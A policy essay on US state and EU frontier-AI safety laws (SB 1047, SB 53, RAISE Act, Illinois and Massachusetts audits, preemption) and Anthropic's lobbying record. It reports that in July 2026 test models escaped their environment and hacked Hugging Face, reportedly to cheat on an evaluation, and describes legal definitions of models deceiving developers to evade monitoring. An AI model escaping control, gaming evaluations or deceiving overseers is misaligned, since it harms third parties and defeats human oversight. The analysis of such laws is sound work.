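Newsom's veto is good evidence for Amodei's claim about the original bill, because a governor who vetoed the softer version would have been very unlikely to sign the stricter one. The obstacle was Newsom rather than the legislature, since the Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May, before Anthropic proposed any changes. Supporters could not count on an override either, because that takes 54 of the 80 votes in the Assembly and the final text had won 49.

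Newsom's veto message objected mainly to the bill's size and cost thresholds, which were in the July text, Anthropic's proposal and the final bill. He did not mention fines, court orders or the Frontier Model Division, which Anthropic had bargained over. If he meant what he wrote, he would have vetoed the bill even if Wiener had accepted all of Anthropic's amendments.

However, the thresholds may not have been decisive. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which also applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations but requires much less of their developers. The strictness of SB 1047, or the hostility of the companies it would have regulated, probably mattered more than he admitted. This explanation fits Amodei's account better than Newsom's.

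It is harder to check whether one neutral company would have changed the result. OpenAI, Google and Meta all stayed opposed and the veto followed, which fits Amodei's theory, but the governor might have vetoed the bill anyway. Musk already ran a frontier developer, and his public support for the bill did not prevent the veto. Amodei could reply that he was describing a necessary condition, not a sufficient one, or that xAI was also too small to count. His word is the only evidence that Anthropic nearly persuaded the others.

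Amodei also thinks the AI safety community pushed too strong a bill and made it a partisan fight on social media, unintentionally strengthening an anti-regulation coalition that shaped the politics of 2025 and 2026. He may be right, but the companies also fought the amended bill, so a milder one might have provoked a similar coalition.

Neither account shows whether a warmer endorsement would have helped. Amodei's phone call suggests that he wanted the bill to pass, but he still repeated the position that its benefits "likely" outweighed its costs. Anthropic later became more critical of the bill. When it endorsed SB 53 in 2025, it wrote of the "prescriptive technical mandates that plagued" SB 1047, although Amodei had told Newsom that the amended bill's burdens were likely to be manageable.

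The comparison with other developers supports the lesser-evil case for backing Anthropic. Of the three companies that describe safety as part of their purpose, it was the only one whose leadership did not oppose the bill. It was also willing to accept annual outside audits and more liability for disasters, which went beyond anything its own framework required. But it objected most to letting the state act before a disaster, which is the power a pessimist most wants it to have. Anthropic argued that the science was too young for detailed rules. In his August letter, Amodei wrote that prescriptive rules could start to make sense in as little as two or three years, which means between August 2026 and August 2027.

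## Disclosure laws in California, New York and the European Union

In June 2025, the experts whom Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047 recommended an approach they called "trust but verify", in which companies decide how to manage their models' risks but disclose enough for outsiders to check. Three weeks later, Wiener rebuilt SB 53 around that advice, as he announced in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026.

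### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the legal archive AGORA's copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning. Any company that trains one is a frontier developer. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties apply only to large developers.

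The law is about catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
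- escaped the control of its developer or user.

Information that people could easily find elsewhere doesn't count, and neither does a fall in share prices.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it decides that a model is dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model's weights, and how it handles risks from models it uses only internally. It must follow the framework and review it every year. If it makes a significant change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It must also publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and the part outside evaluators played in them. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of risks from internal use.

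Frontier developers of any size must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. There are four kinds of incident:

- someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, and this causes death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk comes about and does harm;
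- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Only the last kind can happen without anyone or anything coming to harm.

The whistleblower rules cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It protects them if they report a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on older California law, which protects reports of lawbreaking but not reports of a danger that breaks no law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blamed late amendments for the narrow coverage.

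The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold. Smaller frontier developers also have to report incidents and publish basic facts about their models, but the act sets no civil penalty for failing to do so.

### What legislators removed, and for whom

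SB 53 was stricter in the summer of 2025 than when Newsom signed it. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September, lists the changes legislators had made since the committee first approved the bill. The table shows the main ones, plus a change to the casualty threshold identified from an earlier California Assembly analysis.

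| Provision | Earlier text | Enacted law |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | From 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue that makes a developer "large" | $100 million | $500 million |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Department of Technology recommends, Legislature decides |
| Whistleblowers | Contractors included | Certain employees only |
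| Assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Critical safety incidents | Some categories without actual harm | Those categories only if harm results |
| False statements about risk | Banned | Banned unless reasonable and in good faith |
| Deaths or serious injuries in a catastrophe | More than 100 | More than 50 |

Only the last change made the bill stricter. Removing the audits weakened "trust but verify" the most, because the law then required plenty of disclosure but no outside check on whether it was true. Dropping contractors made this worse because, as the committee pointed out, the new rules would not protect outside auditors and red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its weaknesses) who spoke up.

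The committee wrote that the amendments were meant "to address opposition concerns", but it didn't say who had asked for each one. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. The industry's written complaints fit that account. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA, whose members include Google and Meta, thanked Wiener for the recent amendments and asked for more. They called a $1 million fine excessive for what might be a paperwork error and wanted companies to have at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They also wanted the bill to state that a developer isn't responsible for models that others have substantially modified.

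The associations' best argument was that the revenue threshold could miss a small company that builds a dangerous model, and they gave the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example. Newsom's own experts had warned against thresholds based on developer size for the same reason. The associations asked for a risk-based framework covering all frontier models, which would have widened the law, although their other requests would have weakened it.

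All three still opposed the bill unless legislators amended it further. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, another industry association, opposed it outright.

### Anthropic's endorsement and OpenAI's letter

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three days after the date of the amended text, so it was endorsing the version without audits. It was the only frontier developer on the committee's list of registered supporters and opponents. The other supporters included labour unions, the Future of Life Institute and dozens of smaller groups.

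Anthropic said it would have preferred a federal standard to a "patchwork" of state laws, but expected AI to advance before Washington agreed on one. It also said the bill's compute threshold might miss some powerful models (and many recent ones do fall below it). It wanted the bill to require more detail about developers' tests and safeguards, and to let regulators update the rules as the technology changes.

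The second and third items on Anthropic's list resemble provisions the legislature had just removed in the September amendments, which simplified the disclosures and ended the attorney general's power to adjust who was covered. This is some evidence that Anthropic hadn't asked for those cuts, although a company can publicly list an improvement without having fought for it. The list doesn't include audits, the $10 million penalty or protection for contractors.

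Amodei later claimed that Anthropic had offered a stronger draft. If so, its private lobbying was more ambitious than its public endorsement, the opposite of what critics usually suspect. Neither the endorsement nor the committee's analysis mentions such a draft. Its contents would affect what it implies about the company, since compulsory audits would have put real constraints on Anthropic, while longer disclosures would mostly have required more of the kind of information it already published.

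OpenAI instead urged California to harmonise its rules with those of other governments. Its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, wrote to Newsom in August 2025 proposing that the state treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models, or had a safety agreement with the relevant federal agency. The letter didn't name SB 53, and OpenAI isn't on the committee's list of opponents, but Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that the company lobbied against the bill.

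The European code is stricter than SB 53 in several ways, so the letter wasn't simply a request for weaker rules. The federal option is harder to defend because the federal agreements are voluntary. A company could have satisfied California by signing a document it was free to abandon. The enacted law contains a much narrower version of the idea. The Office of Emergency Services may accept compliance with a federal rule on incident reporting if that rule is at least roughly as strict as California's.

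### How much the law added

In the act's findings, the legislature acknowledged that the major developers had already adopted safety frameworks voluntarily, though not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Anthropic made the same point in favour of the bill, writing that the bill would "formalize practices" that Anthropic and many other companies already followed.

SB 53 made it illegal for a company to ignore its own framework or mislead the public about it. It also made the incident reports, the summaries about internal use and the anonymous channel for employees compulsory. Anthropic argued that without such a law, companies under competitive pressure would have growing reasons to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes. The law makes it harder to cut back quietly, though a company can still do so openly.

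Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defend SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Governments may lock in rules that don't work if they regulate too early, or leave the public exposed if they wait. A disclosure law lets officials learn about the risks before they decide what to require. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a first step and expect California to need stronger evaluation and better incident reports. Two contributors to their report have since joined companies that the law regulates. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who co-led Newsom's expert group, went to Anthropic, and Dean Ball, an adviser on the report, went to OpenAI. Their moves show how small the pool of experts is, but they don't prove bias, because both men moved after finishing their work on the report.

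Anthropic's endorsement is stronger evidence that it is willing to accept costly rules than the endorsement in the earlier worked example. There, endorsing a rule that the company already met raised an observer's belief from 50% to only about 56%, assuming 70% of companies unwilling to accept costly rules would do the same. But OpenAI, Google and Microsoft also had frameworks, according to Anthropic's letter, and none of them registered support. If the true share is nearer 30%, the same endorsement raises the observer's belief to 75%.

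Anthropic's support for SB 53 shows that the company will accept a mild rule, one that makes it publicly accountable for promises it writes itself. This doesn't show whether the company would support letting the state stop dangerous training, as some pessimists want.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from their test environment, reached the open internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Quiroz-Gutierrez writes that the models were reportedly looking for information to help them cheat on an internal evaluation. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days.

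SB 53 required none of these disclosures, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, citing Politico. The law counts losing control of a model as an incident only if it causes death or injury, which a data breach rarely does. The committee's analysis doesn't specify which categories of incident the 2025 amendments narrowed, so it is unclear whether the earlier draft would have covered the hack. The law was meant to warn the public about dangerous AI, but the public learned of the hack because OpenAI chose to disclose it.

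On 21 August OpenAI's global affairs team asked California to strengthen the law by requiring developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to protect them better against cyber threats throughout development. IT之家's *OpenAI一改此前立场，呼吁加州强化AI安全法案* (2026) reports that the company justified its change of position with what it called "reverse federalism", arguing that since Congress had passed no meaningful law, states should adopt compatible safeguards that could become the basis of a national standard.

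Constantin describes OpenAI as the first major AI lab to call for changes to the law. This is correct for the enacted law, but Anthropic had named its three improvements to the bill before it passed.

OpenAI may have had a commercial motive for asking for the rule. It said its new safeguards had needed substantial engineering work and caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Having paid for them, it could gain if its competitors had to do the same, as Xcel did when it came to support renewable energy standards. Darren Kimura, a technology executive whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, made a similar point about rivals with fewer resources. But the rule would also have covered OpenAI's own worst failure, and the costs OpenAI described were large for the company too.

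The request was narrowly worded. OpenAI wanted the monitoring to look for conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. That describes the Hugging Face hack well, but it would not obviously cover a model that escaped its test environment without breaking into anything, or one that sabotaged safety research inside the company, which many pessimists fear more. The request also came ten days before the Legislature's regular session ended on 31 August, which limited what it could achieve.

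Newsom acted after the session was over. He had signed two laws on 9 September that set standards for outside AI auditors, both with OpenAI's support, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). Neither obliges a developer to hire one. On 18 September he issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which gave officials until 16 November to recommend changes to the state's AI safety laws. He asked them to consider four:

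- placing independent verification organisations inside large developers' labs;
- independent verification of the frameworks and reports that companies file;
- a "kill switch" for frontier models, with regular outside checks that it works;
- a wider definition of critical safety incidents that includes "a range of loss-of-control incidents", among them the recent ones.

The fourth of these overlaps with OpenAI's request but is broader, because loss of control includes more than hacking a third party. In *Newsom Orders California Agencies to Develop New AI Safety Plans* (2026), a CalMatters article republished by Lost Coast Outpost, Jeanne Kuang noted that some of the ideas came from SB 1047. She attributed Newsom's change of mind to growing public alarm and mentioned that he was likely to run for president in 2028.

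On 18 November, the California Governor's office announced recommendations that went further still (*Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Under them, the state, "not companies themselves", would set baseline safety standards, and developers would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors. The recommendations are not binding unless the Legislature enacts them.

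The recommendations arrived during the period when Amodei had thought prescriptive rules might start to make sense. Anthropic's response to a bill based on them will therefore test whether timing was really why it objected to state standards in 2024.

The episode gives some support to pessimists who see weak laws as groundwork for stronger ones. By late 2026 California had a definition of a frontier developer, a list of known gaps and an office that received incident reports, so officials could propose amendments within two months. But the hacks seem to have changed Newsom's mind, and they came to light independently of the law. The first official summary of incident reports is not due until 2027, and it will combine the reports and omit company names.

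### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before California had settled on SB 53. Assemblymember Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored it. Like SB 53, the bill required safety frameworks, but it gave companies only 72 hours to report an incident and protected contractors as well as employees. Penalties could reach $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill also barred developers from releasing a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have done.

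Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2025 that the company had no official position on the bill, but he worried that it was too broad and could hurt smaller companies. Gounardes replied that Clark was wrong. The bill applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing to train frontier models, so few small companies had reason to fear it. Clark's concern makes more sense for a start-up with rich investors and little revenue, which could meet a spending threshold but not one based on revenue.

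A New York governor has more influence over the final text of a bill than a California governor does. While the bill awaited Governor Kathy Hochul's decision, MultiState (2025), a firm that tracks state legislation, noted that she could ask for amendments. In practice, the governor and the sponsors agree on changes, the governor signs the bill as passed, and the legislature passes the changes the following year. The most important bargaining therefore happens in the months after the public votes, when outsiders see little of it.

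Technology companies lobbied Hochul during those months. She first proposed replacing most of the bill with language from SB 53, then reached a compromise with the sponsors and signed the bill in December 2025. The agreed version uses SB 53's structure and $500 million revenue threshold, keeps the 72-hour deadline, and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. It drops the ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models and cuts the maximum fines by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

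Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the signed law and called on Congress to act. Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of external affairs, said that two of the largest states had now enacted transparency legislation and that this should inspire Congress to build on it.

The rewrite addressed Clark's main worry, because a start-up with little revenue would no longer face the full duties. That doesn't prove Anthropic asked for it, and many companies wanted a milder bill. But Anthropic did not publicly defend the release ban when it mattered, between June and December, and a pessimist would have valued that part of the RAISE Act most. Anthropic's record in New York is therefore weaker than its record in California, where it supported SB 53 while its rivals stayed silent or lobbied against it. It gave the New York bill its clear support only once the outcome was settled, at the same time as OpenAI.

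### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act covers far more than disclosure, but its duties for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025, resemble those in the two state laws. Every provider must keep technical documentation, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The law presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the state laws. Regulators can also consider other evidence, including a model's capabilities and number of users, and a scientific panel can alert them to a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

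These duties are broad, so the European Commission had independent experts draft a code of practice explaining how to meet them. Bengio was one of the chairs. The final text of July 2025 has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Its signatories must decide in advance what level of risk they will accept and send the Commission's AI Office a safety report on each model. They must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. They have two days to report a serious incident that causes major disruption to critical infrastructure, and up to 15 days for less urgent harms.

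Developers had tried for years to limit the European rules. In 2022 OpenAI told EU officials that general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk. In late 2023 France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of such systems should regulate themselves. This suited the French developer Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha, which had both lobbied for lighter rules. Legislators kept the binding duties anyway. In July 2025 Mistral's chief executive joined dozens of other European business leaders in asking the EU to delay the Act by two years, and Mistral signed the code within weeks.

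Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed as well. Anthropic praised the code and asked that the rules stay flexible. Google signed but warned that the Act and the code could slow the development of AI in Europe and expose trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

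The code is voluntary, but the Act binds everyone who sells a covered model in the EU, and signing the code is the simplest way to demonstrate compliance. A company that refuses has to convince the Commission in some other way. Signing was probably easier for most developers whatever they thought of regulation, so Anthropic's signature is weak evidence that it is more committed to the rules than OpenAI or Google are.

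Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order the provider to reduce a risk, and restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, the maximum is $300 million, or 300 times California's maximum for a single violation. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models they released before August 2025 into compliance.

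| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, June 2025 | RAISE Act, agreed version | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main threshold | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | $100 million spent on training | 10^26 operations and $500 million revenue | 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days |
| Power over dangerous models | None | Ban on release | None | Commission can restrict or withdraw them |
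| Maximum fine | $1 million | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |

The European Union's law is the strictest of these, and a cautious developer can claim the least credit for it. European legislators settled its main terms in December 2023, while several AI companies were lobbying for lighter ones. That weakens the premise that binding rules depend on support from a frontier developer, although American politics may be different. In California, the one developer that supported SB 53 at least helped the bill's sponsors show that a company could operate under it.

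Even the European law has a gap that matters to pessimists, because its duties apply to models that a company places on the European market. A developer could keep a dangerous model for its own research and largely avoid those duties. The two models that hacked Hugging Face were still in internal testing.

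## State laws that require outside audits

California's legislators removed a requirement for outside audits from SB 53 before they passed it. New York dropped a similar requirement from the RAISE Act during negotiations, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026). In July 2026, Illinois became the first state to require outside audits. The Massachusetts Senate voted that month for a stricter requirement, which Anthropic supports and OpenAI and Google oppose.

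An audit requirement constrains a company more than a disclosure requirement does because someone outside the company also checks whether it followed its own framework. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each model can help someone make biological weapons, then skips the test to meet a release date. That would violate SB 53, but the attorney general might never find out unless an employee spoke up. An auditor would ask for the test results, find none, and say so in a report whose findings the developer doesn't control.

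Such an audit does not fix a weak framework. An independent evaluation goes further because the evaluator judges for itself how dangerous the model is, but this is harder to do well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) expects outside assessment to reduce conflicts of interest, but warns that researchers still struggle to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to.

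### What makes an outside check strict

A company that picks and pays its own auditor can pick a lenient one, and an auditor who wants the contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. Banning fees that depend on the audit's result doesn't remove that incentive. A state could do more by licensing auditors or paying them from a common fund. The federal text that leaked from Anthropic would instead have let evaluators certify themselves.

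An auditor's access matters as much as its independence. An auditor who sees only documents can confirm that a test took place, but may need to examine the model itself to find what the test missed. An embedded evaluator, with continuing access close to an employee's, would see the most. If audits are yearly, a model released the day after one could go unexamined for almost a year. A damning report may only embarrass the developer, or it may lead to a fine or an order to withdraw the model.

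The table compares the yearly audit in Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) with the evaluation in *Senate No. 3224* (2026), a Massachusetts Senate amendment to a larger bill.

| | Illinois audit | Massachusetts evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| What the outsider judges | Whether the developer has substantially complied with the law and its own framework | How great each catastrophic risk is, and whether the developer's own risk report is sound |
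| Who approves the outsider | Nobody; it must be competent, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other | It certifies its own independence; the attorney general must publish standards and explore licensing |
| Who pays | The developer, whatever the result | The developer, whatever the result, unless the attorney general finds other funding |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary, including unredacted documents | The same, plus the developer's most capable models and answers to questions |
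| How often | Every year | At least every 120 days |
| Who publishes the report | The developer, with redactions | The evaluator, with redactions |

Both texts let the developer require outside auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to take notes or copy documents. Developers have good reason to worry about leaks, but an auditor who can't take notes will find it hard to write a detailed report.

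### What Illinois requires

Illinois's SB 315 takes most of its structure from California's law, including the thresholds and the duty to publish and follow a safety framework. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, as in New York. Illinois also kept California's narrow definition of an incident, so the law would probably not have covered the Hugging Face hack, which happened two months after the legislature passed the bill in May 2026.

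Apart from the audit, the law has two features that California's lacks. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in Illinois unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. This is registration rather than licensing, because the statement covers matters such as the company's addresses and major owners, not the model's safety. Illinois also lets a developer comply by following an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule requires independent audits too. A voluntary agreement with a federal agency, of the kind OpenAI proposed to California, would probably not qualify.

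Only the attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). A $3 million penalty is 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company that the law counts as large. The developer must send the state a copy of each audit report, but may first remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audits start a year later, so nobody yet knows how strict the auditors will be.

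### Two views of liability

Before OpenAI and Anthropic both supported SB 315, they took opposite sides on another Illinois bill. SB 3444, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would have protected a developer from liability for "critical harms" unless it had caused them intentionally or recklessly. A developer could have qualified by publishing a safety protocol and a transparency report, by agreeing to the European Union's safety requirements, or by signing a suitable agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had suggested the last two options to Newsom in 2025.

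*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reported in April that the protection would have covered the death or serious injury of 100 or more people and property damage above $1 billion. OpenAI backed the bill, arguing that it would reduce the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology. Anthropic opposed it and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card".

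Two law professors Munis interviewed also thought the bill too lenient. Anat Lior of Drexel University said that courts typically disregard a company's state of mind when its activities are highly dangerous, and that intent would be very hard to prove in AI cases. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible", because companies would get almost total protection in return for very little. Experts expected the bill to fail, and it was still in a Senate committee in mid-April, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026).

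Anthropic's opposition was consistent with its proposal for SB 1047, which relied on liability after a disaster. If it had then accepted a shield against that liability, it would have given up most of what it had proposed.

Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 3261, which combined safety plans and incident reports with liability when chatbots seriously harm children. That liability would probably have exposed OpenAI more than Anthropic, since far more people use ChatGPT than Claude. Anthropic's support for SB 3261 is therefore weaker evidence about its motives than its opposition to a liability shield that would have benefited it.

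### Who shaped SB 315

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 on 21 May, after an amendment replaced its entire text, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Organisational requirement in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*. The vote was 52 to 5, and the House approved the bill 110 to 0 the following week, as the Daily Herald's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reported. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. TechNet, the trade association that had also fought SB 53, objected that private auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards or certification.

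In the December post that 凤凰网 translated, Amodei says Anthropic played a key part in winning what he calls the strongest such law in the country. The Daily Herald offers some support for this. It lists Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the advocacy group Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency among those whose concerns legislators addressed in amendments. Those amendments clarified who could serve as an auditor, what an audit had to cover and how to protect confidential information. Legislators also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and ruled out lawsuits by private citizens.

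It is hard to tell from this list whether Anthropic made the bill stronger. Clearer qualifications could keep out incompetent auditors, while better protection for secrets mainly helps developers. The Daily Herald does not report who requested which change. Audits had other supporters too. Representative Daniel Didech, who sponsored SB 315 in the Illinois House, had also introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, which provided for audits of large developers.

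OpenAI's support may have mattered just as much, since it gave the bill the backing of a large company, which Amodei thought SB 1047 had lacked. It therefore seems plausible that Anthropic played a "key part", but the evidence doesn't show that Illinois owes its audits to Anthropic.

### Massachusetts and the four-month evaluation

Senator Barry Finegold filed the Massachusetts Senate's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* in January 2025, before SB 53 passed. Citizen Portal's summary of the bill's hearing lists outside audits among its provisions. By July 2026, the AI rules had become milder and moved into an economic development bill, the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3178*. Those rules largely followed SB 53 and left audits to a commission, which would study them and report by March 2027.

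Senator Rush's amendment abolished the commission and required the audits immediately. It added a public risk report every 180 days, covering released models and any much more capable ones the company uses only internally. The report must contain enough evidence for a reasonable person to reach a similar conclusion about the danger. The independent evaluators then review it and state whether they disagree. They must also assess whether the models can automate AI research, and whether that makes catastrophe more likely or harder to prevent. For a pessimist, these are large improvements on SB 53, which doesn't require an outsider to assess how dangerous a model is.

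The Massachusetts text also defines a critical safety incident more broadly. Losing control of a model would count if it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, even if nobody was hurt, so the Hugging Face hack might have qualified.

Even so, a developer could lawfully keep using a model that an evaluator had found extremely dangerous. *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026) points out that the state could not use the findings to halt development. The maximum fines are the same as in Illinois, and they apply to false statements, missing documents and breaches of the company's own framework, but not to danger itself. A critical evaluation could still help the attorney general prove that a developer had misled the public about a risk.

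Anthropic called the Massachusetts bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". OpenAI asked for the Illinois model instead. Donnie Fowler, who leads OpenAI's state policy work, told Ryan that inconsistent laws bring confusion rather than safety. Fowler compared the Illinois audit to a yearly car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluation to taking the engine apart and rebuilding it every few months. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* reports that Google also opposed the bill.

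OpenAI also warned that the reviews would delay models that could defend against cyberattacks. This warning isn't well supported, because the amendment doesn't require any release to wait for an evaluation. But repeated reviews would still take up the time of staff who prepare releases, and there may be too few qualified evaluators to do good work every four months. Fowler's own comparison also supports the main argument for the proposal, since a car inspector who checks only the lights won't find a faulty engine.

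This split is better evidence about Anthropic than the company's support for SB 315, which OpenAI also backed. Anthropic supported the Massachusetts rule before the outcome was known, even though the rule would bind it as tightly as its rivals. It might gain if evaluations cost its competitors more, but OpenAI and Google can easily afford them. A day after Ryan's article appeared, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, so it evidently objected to this kind of rule, not to all stricter rules.

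The dispute also bears on whether weak laws help or hinder strong ones. Massachusetts senators copied their yearly audit requirement almost word for word from the Illinois act and built on it, while OpenAI cited the same act as a reason to go no further.

The proposal may not become law. The House had passed its version of the economic development bill 148 to 2, without any rules for frontier AI. Six legislators from the two chambers, including Finegold, have been negotiating a common text since 30 July. They were still negotiating in early December, and the bill fails if both chambers don't pass it by 5 January 2027, according to Mendelsohn's *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (2026). If they do pass it, Governor Maura Healey, who left the AI rules out of her original proposal, would still have to sign it.

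### Amodei's claim about other states

Amodei writes that once SB 53 passed, Anthropic could push for stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts. Anthropic has clearly supported the Massachusetts bill in public, and the bill is stronger than SB 53. The company also seems to have courted the bill's sponsor, Finegold. He is pictured in Moberg (2026), *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*, at an Axios event in the autumn where he argued for state safeguards with Anthropic's logo on the backdrop. But Finegold had proposed audits eight months before SB 53 became law, so Anthropic joined a campaign he had already begun.

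Amodei names no bills, sponsors or results for the other four states, so his account is too vague to earn the company much credit. Cesar Fernandez, who runs Anthropic's state lobbying, did tell WIRED (2026) that transparency and self-reporting are no longer enough for the most powerful systems, which matches Amodei's general description.

Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, count Illinois as only the third state, after California and New York, to impose transparency, safety and reporting duties on large AI developers. By that count, none of the four had enacted a comparable law by early July 2026. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS found that the most demanding state bills across the country have stalled, and that those that became law are modest and mirror what the industry already does.

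## Federal preemption of state AI laws

Congress could override most of these state laws with a single law, and stop states from enacting more, because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme over state law. This is called preemption, and it matters a great deal to pessimists who hope that modest state laws will lead to strict ones, because it could end that process early.

### Floors and ceilings

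Suppose a state requires large developers to undergo a yearly outside audit, and Congress then passes a law that only requires them to publish a safety framework. If the federal law is a floor, states may set stricter rules, so developers must do both. If it is a ceiling, the state can no longer enforce the audit requirement, and developers only have to publish the framework.

| | Must the developer publish a framework? | Does an outsider check that it follows it? | Can states add stricter rules later? |
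|---|---|---|---|
| No federal law | Only if a state requires it | Yes | Yes |
| Federal floor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Federal ceiling | Yes | No | No |

The ceiling can leave less regulation than if Congress had done nothing. People in states that have no AI law may gain little from it, because a framework that a company publishes to satisfy California is already online for everyone. But people in every state lose when the ceiling blocks a state's audits, because a developer usually sells the same model in all fifty states, and an auditor who catches a skipped safety test for one state has caught it for the others too. A ceiling also stops states from reacting to new evidence. After the Hugging Face hack, California's officials could recommend stricter rules within months, but under a ceiling they would have had to wait for Congress.

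Something similar happened after Vermont passed a law in 2014 requiring labels on genetically modified food. Less than a month after the law took effect, President Obama signed a law that banned such state rules and replaced them with a far weaker federal one (Fu and Phillips-Robins, *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?*, 2025). The weaker rule may have been better in that case, because experts broadly agreed that the food posed no extra risk, but there is no such agreement about frontier AI.

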